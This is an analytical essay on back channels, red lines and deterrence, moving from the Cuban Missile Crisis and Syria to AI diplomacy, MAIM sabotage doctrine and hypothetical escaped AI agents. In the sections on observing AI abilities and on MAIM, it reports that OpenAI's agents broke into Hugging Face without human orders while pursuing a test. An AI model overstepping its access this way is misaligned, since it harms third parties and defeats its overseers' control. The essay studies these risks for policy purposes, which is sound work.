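Soviet officials were no more honest through official channels. By his own account, Robert Kennedy warned Anatoly Dobrynin on September 4 that missiles in Cuba would have the gravest consequences, and Dobrynin assured him it would never happen. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI* recounts that when the Soviet foreign minister spoke with the president on October 18, he defended the arms shipments without mentioning missiles. In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, the president complained that he had received explicit assurances "both publicly and privately".

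Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin may have been sincere when he assured Robert Kennedy in 1962 that Moscow would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. He later said that Moscow had not told him about them. An AI company's policy chief could also unknowingly mislead a rival government by saying that no agent had escaped, if her engineers had not yet told her that one had.

### A letter that took eleven hours

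Official messages were slow. A messenger delivered Khrushchev's letter of October 26 to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, and embassy staff had to translate it and send it by telegram. According to the State Department's header on *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the letter went to the White House at 9:15 p.m., about eleven and a half hours after delivery. Khrushchev suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there, but he did not explicitly offer to remove the missiles.

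When the crisis ended two days later, both leaders communicated publicly because it was faster. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal by radio. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy explained that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not reached him. The two governments set up their hotline the following year.

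### The reporter and the KGB officer

While Khrushchev's letter was on its way, John Scali, an ABC News reporter, had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB station chief there. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a settlement. The Soviets would dismantle the bases under United Nations supervision, Cuban leader Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered this Moscow's first concrete offer. That evening, Scali told Feklisov that the highest authority saw "real possibilities" in it.

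Moscow had made no such offer. Fursenko and Naftali report in *Using KGB Documents* that Feklisov's cable attributed the idea to Scali, who had wondered aloud why Castro could not propose something similar. The cable reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. on October 27, nearly a day after Khrushchev had sent his letter, and sat in the KGB chairman's office for another four hours. By the time the foreign ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had sent Kennedy a second letter, also demanding that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

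Scali and Feklisov never agreed on who proposed the terms. In his memoirs, Feklisov denied that they had discussed a settlement over lunch, which contradicts his own cable. In a family account published by the Russian International Affairs Council, Scali presents American terms at meetings at 11 a.m. and about 4:30 p.m., but Scali put the lunch at 1:30 p.m. and the second meeting after 7:30 p.m. Fursenko and Naftali think the two men, both afraid of war, probably revived a formula that the UN secretary-general had been suggesting since October 24.

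The confusion did no obvious harm, because Khrushchev was already moving toward similar terms. But it encouraged the White House to read a firm offer into his vague letter, which made his second letter look even more like a retreat from an agreement. American officials might have discovered the mistake by asking Moscow, but a reply would have taken hours, and they did not think they had that long.

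### Robert Kennedy's offer

On October 27, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening, the president sent Khrushchev a formal letter accepting the terms implied on October 26. The letter did not mention the American missiles in Turkey, which the president sent his brother to discuss with Dobrynin.

*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) records what each side would have to do. The Soviets would stop work on the bases and, under international control, make the missiles unusable. The Americans would lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if that was the only obstacle. But the president would need four or five months, and could say nothing in public, because NATO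 had formally approved the missiles there. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day.

The participants later gave conflicting accounts, which the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, has collected.

| Account | The threat | The missiles in Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Dobrynin's cable, October 27, 1962 | The United States might bomb the bases in an extreme case. The deadline was "a request, and not an ultimatum". | The president was ready to agree, in secret. |
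| Robert Kennedy's memoir, 1969 | If the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them". | There could be no exchange, but the missiles would soon be gone anyway. |
| Khrushchev's memoirs, 1970 and 1974 | The president feared that his own military might overthrow him. | Kennedy promised to remove them in exchange. |
| Dean Rusk's memoir, 1990 | There was never any danger of a military takeover. | Kennedy was to pass this on as information, not as a public pledge. |

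Dobrynin's cable is the best evidence, because he wrote it that night for leaders who had to act on it. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, supported his account of Turkey in 1989, when he admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir and removed a "very explicit" statement that the missiles were part of the deal. On the alleged fear of a coup, Dobrynin reported only that some generals were "itching for a fight", so Khrushchev probably exaggerated or misremembered.

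After the crisis, the two sides still could not agree on what to call the promise. Dobrynin reported on October 30 that when Khrushchev put it in writing, Robert Kennedy returned the letter and asked to keep the matter oral. In a memo released by the National Security Archive, Kennedy wrote that Dobrynin had accepted that there was "no arrangement". But Kennedy also wrote that he had repeated the timetable of four or five months. The United States removed the missiles by the following April.

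The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) objects that the meeting used the front channel, because the president's chosen envoy was talking to the official ambassador. That describes the participants fairly, but the promise about Turkey was private and deniable, and the American officials who knew of it hid it for years.

The meeting probably did not change Khrushchev's mind, because he had already decided to give in and had told his colleagues so before Dobrynin's cable arrived. The warning of an American attack then encouraged them to hurry. It seems to have been genuine, because on October 29 Kennedy told two military chiefs that he had decided to begin air strikes the next day. Both leaders were already looking for a way out by the time of the meeting, so the episode is better evidence that a private message can speed up a settlement than that it can create one.

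A back channel may have made October 27 more dangerous. Four days earlier, two journalists acting for Robert Kennedy had suggested to Bolshakov that the superpowers trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, apparently without the president's approval. The American Interest argues that this probably encouraged Khrushchev to demand the trade in public. But the columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed the same trade in print. The Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, told Castro that Moscow had not thought of the trade before Lippmann did, according to Raymond Garthoff's introduction to documents published alongside Fursenko and Naftali's article. Mikoyan was hiding the secret understanding from Castro at the time, so his statement is not conclusive.

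### Why a private threat can work

Fearon's argument about bluffing seems to apply especially well to private threats. A leader who threatens a rival in public and then backs down looks weak at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. The public doesn't hear a private threat, so a bluffer can make one as easily as a leader who means it, and economists call such messages cheap talk.

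One reply is that leaders who bluff will find it harder to persuade anyone later. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) credits this idea to the political scientist Anne Sartori. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) adds that even a private threat can damage the whole relationship between two states. A leader who does not intend to fight therefore has a reason not to make threats.

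*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) considers the threatened leader, who also has a public to worry about. Suppose state A would lose 2 by giving in to state B's demand, another 4 if A's public saw it do so, and 10 if B carried out its threat. A should give in to a public threat only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to act, but to a private threat if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to act. A would therefore give in to a private threat it thought B was only 30% likely to carry out, just as it would to a public threat it thought B was 70% likely to carry out. These numbers simplify Kurizaki's model, but they illustrate its main result, that a private threat can be less credible than a public one and equally effective. Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute between the United States and Canada over the Alaskan border.

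Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) explains why private promises can be believable. A leader who makes a secret concession gives the rival information that could hurt him at home or among his allies. After the meeting on October 27, Moscow could have embarrassed Kennedy and divided NATO by publishing what his brother had said about Turkey. Kennedy would have been unwise to take that risk for a promise he meant to break.

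Rivals can also keep a secret together without communicating. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots flying aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings fought American pilots in the Korean War. American officials knew but kept quiet, because public anger could have pushed both governments into a wider war. B could similarly block an AI agent without announcing where it came from. That would keep B's public calm, but A would not learn from this that the agent had escaped.

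### Measuring words in the Berlin crisis

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) tests whether private statements matter, using the dispute over West Berlin between 1958 and 1963. It uses 3,977 State Department telegrams to represent private Soviet statements, 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases to represent public ones, and 3,726 White House documents to measure how worried American leaders were. It also draws on 91 hostile actions, such as halted convoys, reported in *The New York Times*.

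The researchers split the documents into passages of up to 300 words and coded about 1,900 of them by hand for signs that the Soviet side was willing to use force. They trained a statistical model on these examples to classify the rest. They then tested whether Soviet threats and actions in a given week were associated with a higher number of White House documents expressing worry, which averaged about 2.5 a week.

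Hostile actions had the largest effect. Over the long run, one more action raised the number of worried documents by about 12 to 15% of the weekly average. One more private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5 to 8%, so even at the top of that range it would take about five threats to produce one extra document. The estimated effect of a public threat was even smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Public statements also varied more in tone, which Katagiri and Min attribute to officials addressing several audiences at once.

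These results challenge the view that public threats are more persuasive because they are harder to take back. Part of the difference may come from the sources, since American diplomats chose which private remarks to report to Washington, whereas the broadcasts arrived in bulk. Most of the private statements also came through ordinary diplomacy, and the study measured alarm, not reassurance. According to its abstract, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* tested the same question in a survey experiment with 1,203 Americans, who found public threats slightly more convincing. However, ordinary citizens do not receive private messages from foreign governments and may judge them differently than officials do.

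### An AI warning without an audience

Suppose B's cyber agency finds A's agent in a hospital network before it has disabled anything. B could privately ask A to stop the agent by midnight and promise not to publicize the intrusion if A does. A's leader could then order the company to shut the agent down without appearing to obey a rival. In the original hospital case, B could not hide the outage, but it could keep quiet about the source until the press demanded answers.

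Private warnings can also leave other people in danger. Australia's parliament, for example, learned of the Medicare incident weeks after the government did. Officials may need time to close a weakness before criminals learn of it, but after that, secrecy mostly protects the company and the ministers. According to an event report from Tufts University, when negotiators keep talks secret for too long, the public can feel blindsided and agreements can fail.

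States outside the channel have even less protection. If A's agent had also entered hospitals in a third country, C, a private agreement between A and B could leave C's doctors to discover the intrusion themselves. In 1962, the Kennedys hid their promise to remove US missiles from Turkey from the Turkish government, and Moscow hid it from Castro. The secret lasted long enough to distort what people learned from the crisis. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) contrasts the public bargain, in which the Soviets received only a vague promise not to invade Cuba, with the private one, which also covered the missiles in Turkey.

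A and B could reduce this danger by separating the technical warning from the accusation. They could immediately give every affected country a list of addresses to block, but keep the agent's origin private for an agreed number of days. This would make C's hospitals safer, though C might work out the origin from the addresses.

### Who could carry the warning

Experts in unofficial dialogues already know many of the people who would have to deal with an AI incident. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for international emergency preparations, including incident reporting. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run separate talks on AI and national security since 2019, and have worked on a shared glossary of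 AI terms that could help translators during a crisis. Neither dialogue has a duty officer on call.

Governments have used such networks to carry real messages before. In 1967, two French intermediaries took an American peace proposal to North Vietnam. One was a scientist active in Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was their link to Washington. The channel worked, but American bombing near Hanoi undermined the proposal, and the North Vietnamese rejected it.

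Contacts between laboratories would be faster because staff could exchange technical details directly. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva the previous year. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, so the meetings would not necessarily have given an OpenAI engineer a contact at Z.ai. An American engineer who called a Chinese competitor about a dangerous weakness might also face questions from the FBI. Companies could lower that risk by agreeing with their governments beforehand on which staff may call and what they may share.

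A third state can help when the rivals do not trust each other's messengers, as Switzerland did between the United States and Iran in 2020, but the extra step can delay the message. Unredacted's *RFK Papers Unveil Original Draft Cable Showing Kennedy's Secret Approach to Castro* (2012) describes an American plan of October 26, 1962, to have Brazil's ambassador in Havana approach Castro. By the time a Brazilian envoy arrived to deliver the message, Khrushchev had already agreed to withdraw the missiles. Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing and has hosted international meetings on AI safety, could carry messages between them in an AI incident. Its officials would need technical staff on call to help them understand the details they forwarded.

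There is no public evidence that any of these routes has carried a warning between rival states about a specific AI incident. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a successful warning might remain secret, as the promise about Turkey did for more than 25 years. The nearest public case is OpenAI's request that Hugging Face replace stolen passwords, but those companies were business partners, not rivals.

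If an expert or engineer brings a warning, the recipient should act on anything it can check safely, such as a list of suspicious addresses, without assuming that the messenger speaks for a government. It should ask for confirmation of any promise or threat through the embassy or the AI incident channel. This would reduce the sender's deniability, but it would also make the recipient less likely to respond to an offer the other government never made.

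## Red lines for AI and what backs them

State B could use a back channel to warn state A about an AI agent already inside B's networks. When B's leader draws a red line, the leader warns A before anything has happened, stating which act would bring a serious response and hoping that A never commits it.

A complete red line has four parts: the forbidden act, a way to tell whether anyone has committed it, the threatened response, and an assurance that a rival that does not cross the line will not suffer that response. Leaders rarely state the assurance aloud. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling explains that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that stopping will keep him safe. A rival that expects retaliation anyway gains nothing by holding back.

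A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. Most governments accept that nobody should attack hospitals, but one state can't tell from that norm what another would do if its hospitals were attacked. A company's safety threshold is a promise about its own product. A developer may commit to adding safeguards or delaying a release once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and it can later rewrite the commitment. A government could base a red line on a norm or a company threshold, but it would have to decide for itself how to respond if the line were crossed.

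### Why clear lines hold, and what they invite

Schelling's best-known example is poison gas. The armies of the Second World War mostly kept it off the battlefield, and he argues that "no gas" was a limit both sides could recognize without negotiating, while "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. Once an army has used a little, it has no obvious place to stop, so each side has a reason to treat the first use as seriously as later ones.

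A clear line also shows a rival how far it can safely go. Schelling gives the example of a child whose parents tell him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth a punishment. *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), by the political scientist Dan Altman, describes how governments look for red lines that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify, and make gains through the gaps. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, it closed the roads and railways without firing on anyone. The Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, so Moscow had to choose between shooting down aircraft and letting them through.

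In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew an unusually precise red line at the United Nations. He said Iran must not complete the stage of enrichment that would give it enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb, which experts put at roughly 250 kilograms. International inspectors regularly reported the size of the stockpile, so everyone could see how close Iran was to the line. Iran kept its stockpile below that amount by converting some of the uranium into another form, so the line may have held. But Iran also installed thousands more centrifuges, which increased its ability to cross the line quickly.

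An invented example shows when a vague red line might work better than a clear one. Suppose A gains 1 from completing a project that B opposes, and a proportional share from completing part of it. B draws a clear line at 60%, and A would lose 0.8 by crossing it. A stops just short and keeps about 0.6, because finishing would leave it with only 0.2. Now suppose A knows only that the line lies somewhere between 40% and 80%, with every point equally likely. Each step through that range adds more to A's expected loss than to its gain, so A stops at 40%, earlier than it did with the clear line.

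But if A would lose only 0.5 by crossing, the clear line works better for B. A still respects the clear line, since stopping gives it 0.6 and finishing gives it 0.5. Under the vague line, the safe stopping point is worth only 0.4, so A finishes the project and accepts the punishment. A vague line therefore suits a government whose threat is both severe and believable. If A thinks B may be bluffing, A's expected loss is smaller and B does better with a clear line.

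### Obama's line in Syria

On August 20, 2012, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about Syria's chemical weapons. Obama said the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would change his calculus. He did not say how many weapons that meant or what he would do. He also offered little assurance to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Obama had called on him to step down a year earlier, so Assad had no reason to think that restraint would end American hostility.

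In June 2013, the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It promised more military support for the opposition but did not attack. On August 21, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, in the Damascus suburbs. The U.S. government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were much lower. This fits Schelling's picture of a child wading deeper, but nobody has shown that Assad planned the earlier attacks to test Obama.

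Obama prepared air strikes. Britain's parliament voted on August 29 against joining them, and two days later Obama asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. On September 9, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia quickly turned the remark into a proposal. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and by June 2014 it had shipped out the roughly 1,300 metric tons of chemicals it had declared.

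Critics consider the red line a failure because Assad's forces used chemical weapons and Obama did not carry out his threat, which they say led other governments to doubt him. Some connect this to Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. That link is weak, because Russia had already invaded Georgia in 2008, long before Obama drew any line. The critics' better argument is that Syria kept some of its chemical weapons. In April 2017, its forces killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun.

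Obama's defenders reply that air strikes could not have destroyed 1,300 tons of chemicals, much of it in places too dangerous to bomb. Obama later said he was proud of his decision. Enforcing the line with missiles did not stop the attacks either. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase after the 2017 attack, but a year later Syrian forces used chlorine at Douma.

The line failed to deter the Ghouta attack, but the threat of strikes probably helped remove most of the stockpile. Syria had refused for two decades to join the treaty, then agreed within days. Kerry had by then named something Assad could do to avoid the strikes, which the 2012 threat had lacked. A bargain was also possible because Russia wanted to keep American missiles away from its ally, and Assad could fight on without sarin more easily than without an air force.

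### What Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024

The understanding that President Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Lima in November 2024 is the most formal red line on AI between the United States and China. In the White House's (2024) text, both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) specifies human control "instead of AI". Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement, according to a White House (2024) transcript.

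Beijing had until then been reluctant to sign up to the principle elsewhere, though it had not rejected it. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China did not sign a non-binding declaration of the same principle at a summit in Seoul two months earlier. Brookings (2025) recounts that American and Chinese experts had meanwhile found in unofficial talks that they agreed on it.

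The statement names an act but gives no way to observe it and no response if it occurs. An outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer is making the decision or approving whatever a computer recommends. At the same meeting, Xi listed four red lines, none of them about AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024): Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. He named no response for those either, but a 2005 Chinese law authorizes force over Taiwan. In May 2026, the South China Morning Post still described more detailed talks on the nuclear understanding as only a possibility.

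The understanding may not need a threat to back it, because neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and each would be in danger from its own mistake as well as the other's. The statement is closer to a norm, and it would be most useful if it led the two militaries to explain what human control means in practice.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is less precise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in at least three ways in one interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own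 target would violate the first version but might comply with the third if a general had ordered the operation.

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

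The Chinese account is broader. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua's report, Xi calls on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the report mentions no agreement on military operations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington had not yet published its own account.

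Bessent's version is still plausible because it fits what Beijing says elsewhere. China Daily (2026) reported that in March a Chinese defense spokesman criticized the U.S. military's use of AI and said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. But if an American officer accused China of breaking the understanding, Beijing could reply that it had only endorsed a general principle.

### Lines that scientists and campaigners have proposed

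Researchers have been more specific about what to forbid. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, and none should seek undue power. None should substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

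The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It suggested some, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that nobody can shut down, but left the choice to governments. As of early December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.

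| Proposed or agreed line | Forbidden act | Way to observe it | Threatened response | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | None | None | None |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Major military operations without a human | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024 | Five dangerous abilities or behaviors | Tests, and registration of powerful models | None by a rival state | None |
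| Global Call, 2025 | Examples only | Left to governments | Calls for enforcement, without naming a penalty | None |

The scientists' red line on cyberattacks shows how hard it is to observe an ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without human orders, but an independent tester might have discovered the ability months earlier. If the line forbids the ability, OpenAI crossed it when it built the agents, but if the line forbids serious harm, OpenAI may not have crossed it, since the agents were trying to solve a test and the damage was limited. A rival government would notice the break-in much more easily than the ability, but too late to prevent it.

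### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed proposal for backing an AI red line with force is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They use "superintelligence" for AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, whereas the Trump administration now uses the word for AI in general. Their argument has five steps:

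1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state. One that lost control of it could endanger them all.
2. Rivals can detect a project that is getting close, and can disrupt it.
3. They would rather disrupt it than live with either danger.
4. Each government knows this, so it is deterred from making a bid for dominance.
5. The threat stays stable if rivals tell each other which projects they would act against and how the pressure would rise.

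The first three steps are a forecast. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reads the paper as predicting that great powers will forcibly stop one another, whether or not anyone recommends it. The fifth step is a recommendation for making that less dangerous.

In Fearon's terms, the first step describes a commitment problem. A state close to superintelligence might sincerely promise not to abuse it, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. MAIM tries to keep either state from reaching superintelligence, but it doesn't make such a promise any easier to enforce.

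### Can rivals tell when to act?

MAIM depends on rivals seeing one another's progress. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that counting chips and data centers can mislead because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model built far more cheaply than its American rivals. Arnold also points out that development is spread over many laboratories and that a government watching for danger may use the same spies to steal designs.

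A government watching a rival's AI projects could raise a false alarm or miss a real bid for dominance. A rival that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service may look as if it is racing for superintelligence, while a real breakthrough may leave few signs. Suppose that 1 in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies raise the alarm over 80% of real bids and 10% of ordinary projects. Among 200 projects, they would flag 8 of the 10 real bids and 19 of the 190 ordinary projects. Only 8 of the 27 alarms, about 30%, would be correct, and 2 real bids would go unnoticed.

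Red lines are harder to enforce when AI progress is fast. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis examines the assumption that rivals could spot a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time. He thinks the last stage of that progress could take days or weeks.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that most projections give months or years. It adds that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Its proposals include inspections and other ways to verify what a data center is doing. In the example above, if inspections cut false alarms from 10% to 1%, about 8 alarms in 10 would be correct. That would be a large improvement, but both governments would have to let the inspectors in. Until they do, the threat depends on spies. A race would be dangerous either way, but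 that isn't evidence that the threat makes it safer.

### An unclear trigger

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but identifying a "bid for dominance" requires judging someone's plans.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a more definite trigger, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems design their successors with full autonomy. But it is easy to approach this line without crossing it. Laboratories already use AI in much of their research. A company could keep one employee to approve each step and truthfully deny that the process was fully autonomous, even if she approved everything within seconds. Iran did something similar with its stockpile.

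They also argue that a line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that line lies. Rivals could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks. But vagueness works best when the threatened loss is enormous, as it is with a nuclear response, and the loss under MAIM may be far smaller. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, point out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by stopping, which would give it little reason to stop.

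Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even when it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking sabotage. If it resisted both pressure and negotiation, others would know more about its intentions. This is reasonable, but it claims less than the fourth step of the original argument, because a dangerous project can become slower and more expensive without being deterred.

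### Sabotage that looks like war

A government whose most important data center suddenly fails cannot know whether more damage will follow, and it may mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and so has a reason to attack first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising and prefers it to a race, but also counts military escalation among its dangers.

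Hendrycks and Khoja present sabotage as self-defense against a state seeking total power, and recommend an agreed series of steps so that a rival can tell when a step is limited. They also claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, and that early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. These claims fit together badly, because a warning is of little use to a government that doesn't know who sent it or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault.

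The reverse mistake, taking an accident for an attack, is also possible, and it matters more for AI incidents. If two governments expect sabotage from each other, an escaped agent will look more like an attack. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into Z.ai instead of Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing who took MAIM seriously would readily have suspected sabotage when they found an American AI inside a Chinese AI company. As in the earlier calculation, that suspicion would have made them harder to reassure, even with a convincing notice.

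The assurance is also weak, because B would gain from slowing A's research even if A stayed well short of the line. A therefore cannot be sure that restraint will protect it. An agreement that both sides could verify would help, since B would then have something to lose by cheating.

### Pressure to hide

A government that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its projects or protect them better. Arnold expects secrecy and perhaps disinformation, with each side pretending to be further behind than it is. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to other kinds of sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

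Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as drastic escalation. They argue that such projects are hard to hide for now because advanced AI needs enormous facilities. But companies also need good security against thieves and terrorists, and a rival cannot easily tell which threat a new defense is for. Secrecy would also harm crisis communication, because a government that had concealed a project could not explain an agent's escape from it without admitting that the project existed.

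In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to gain some years while states move toward a more verifiable arrangement. They distinguish it from nuclear deterrence because sabotage would come before the danger rather than in retaliation for an attack. Other proposals are meant to reduce the need for threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a country's AI industry better able to withstand an attack, which should leave a rival less to gain by striking first. If states believed they could survive a rival's lead, the third step of the MAIM argument would be much weaker. Whether they could survive it depends on how large and lasting the lead would be, which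 nobody knows yet.

### When an accident crosses the line

Suppose that before the hospital outage, B's president had threatened serious retaliation for any AI attack that shut down B's hospitals. Whether the outage crossed that line depends on whether "attack" refers to the harm to the hospitals or to someone's intent to cause it.

A threat can't directly deter an agent's escape, because nobody chose it, but the threat can give A a reason to supervise its companies. Suppose such an outage had a 10% chance of happening each year under weak supervision and a 4% chance under strict supervision. If A expected to lose 10 from B's retaliation, strict supervision would save it an average of 0.6 a year, and would be worthwhile if A spent less than that on it. But a 4% annual risk adds up to about one chance in three over ten years. If an outage did happen, B's president would have to either punish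 A for an accident it had tried to prevent or back down in public.

President Kennedy faced a similar choice in 1962. On October 23, he and his advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba, American aircraft would attack the site that fired it. When a missile did shoot one down four days later, he held back, even though he did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without asking Moscow. He could change his mind quite easily because he had not announced the plan, whereas B's president has already made her threat in front of the voters.

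She could exempt accidents from the red line. A would welcome this, but so would any government planning an attack it could disguise as a test. The exemption should therefore depend on logs that B's engineers can check, not on A's word.

A better red line would cover what A does after it learns of an attack. B could announce that it will retaliate if it tells A about an attack from a system in A and the attack continues 24 hours later. Both governments would know when the message arrived, and B's engineers could see whether the attack had stopped. B's assurance that it won't retaliate if the attack stops would also be believable, since A could avoid retaliation by shutting the agent down. The deadline has to give A's officials enough time to find the company responsible.

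A could abuse this line by ordering a short attack and stopping it before the deadline. B would need a separate line against attacks that A's government ordered, and would need to enforce it even if the evidence appeared months later. A less cynical government might let the agent run until the twenty-third hour while the company tried to save its work.

B's president can still move toward this position after the outage. She could say that her red line forbids attacks, that investigators will establish whether the outage was one, and that A has a fixed number of days to hand over the logs and prove that the agent has stopped. Some voters will call that a retreat, as many Americans did when Obama turned to Congress. But if A refuses, she will be responding to a decision by A's leaders rather than to a faulty setting in a company's test.

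## Pre-notified and proportionate responses

If A refuses to hand over the logs, B's president will have to retaliate or back down. If she retaliates, she must decide whether to warn A beforehand and how much harm to do.

A response can be pre-notified or proportionate without being both. In August 1923, gunmen in Greece killed Enrico Tellini, an Italian general who was helping to mark the border with Albania. Mussolini sent Greece an ultimatum. When Athens accepted only part of it, Italian officers told the governor of Corfu that they would open fire unless he surrendered, then shelled the island and killed at least 15 people. Italy had given warning, but its response was grossly excessive, and the crime has never been solved. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed 150 people because they were "not proportionate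 to shooting down an unmanned drone". American officials later told reporters about the small, unannounced response that the U.S. military carried out instead, an attack on a computer system Iran used to plan attacks on tankers.

### Proportion to what?

B can make its response proportionate to the injury or to its aim. Suppose the hospital outage caused $20 million in losses, and B wants A to hand over the logs. If a loss of $2 million would persuade A, a response costing A $20 million would match the injury but exceed what the aim requires. If A would give in only after losing $200 million, a response large enough to work would be ten times the injury.

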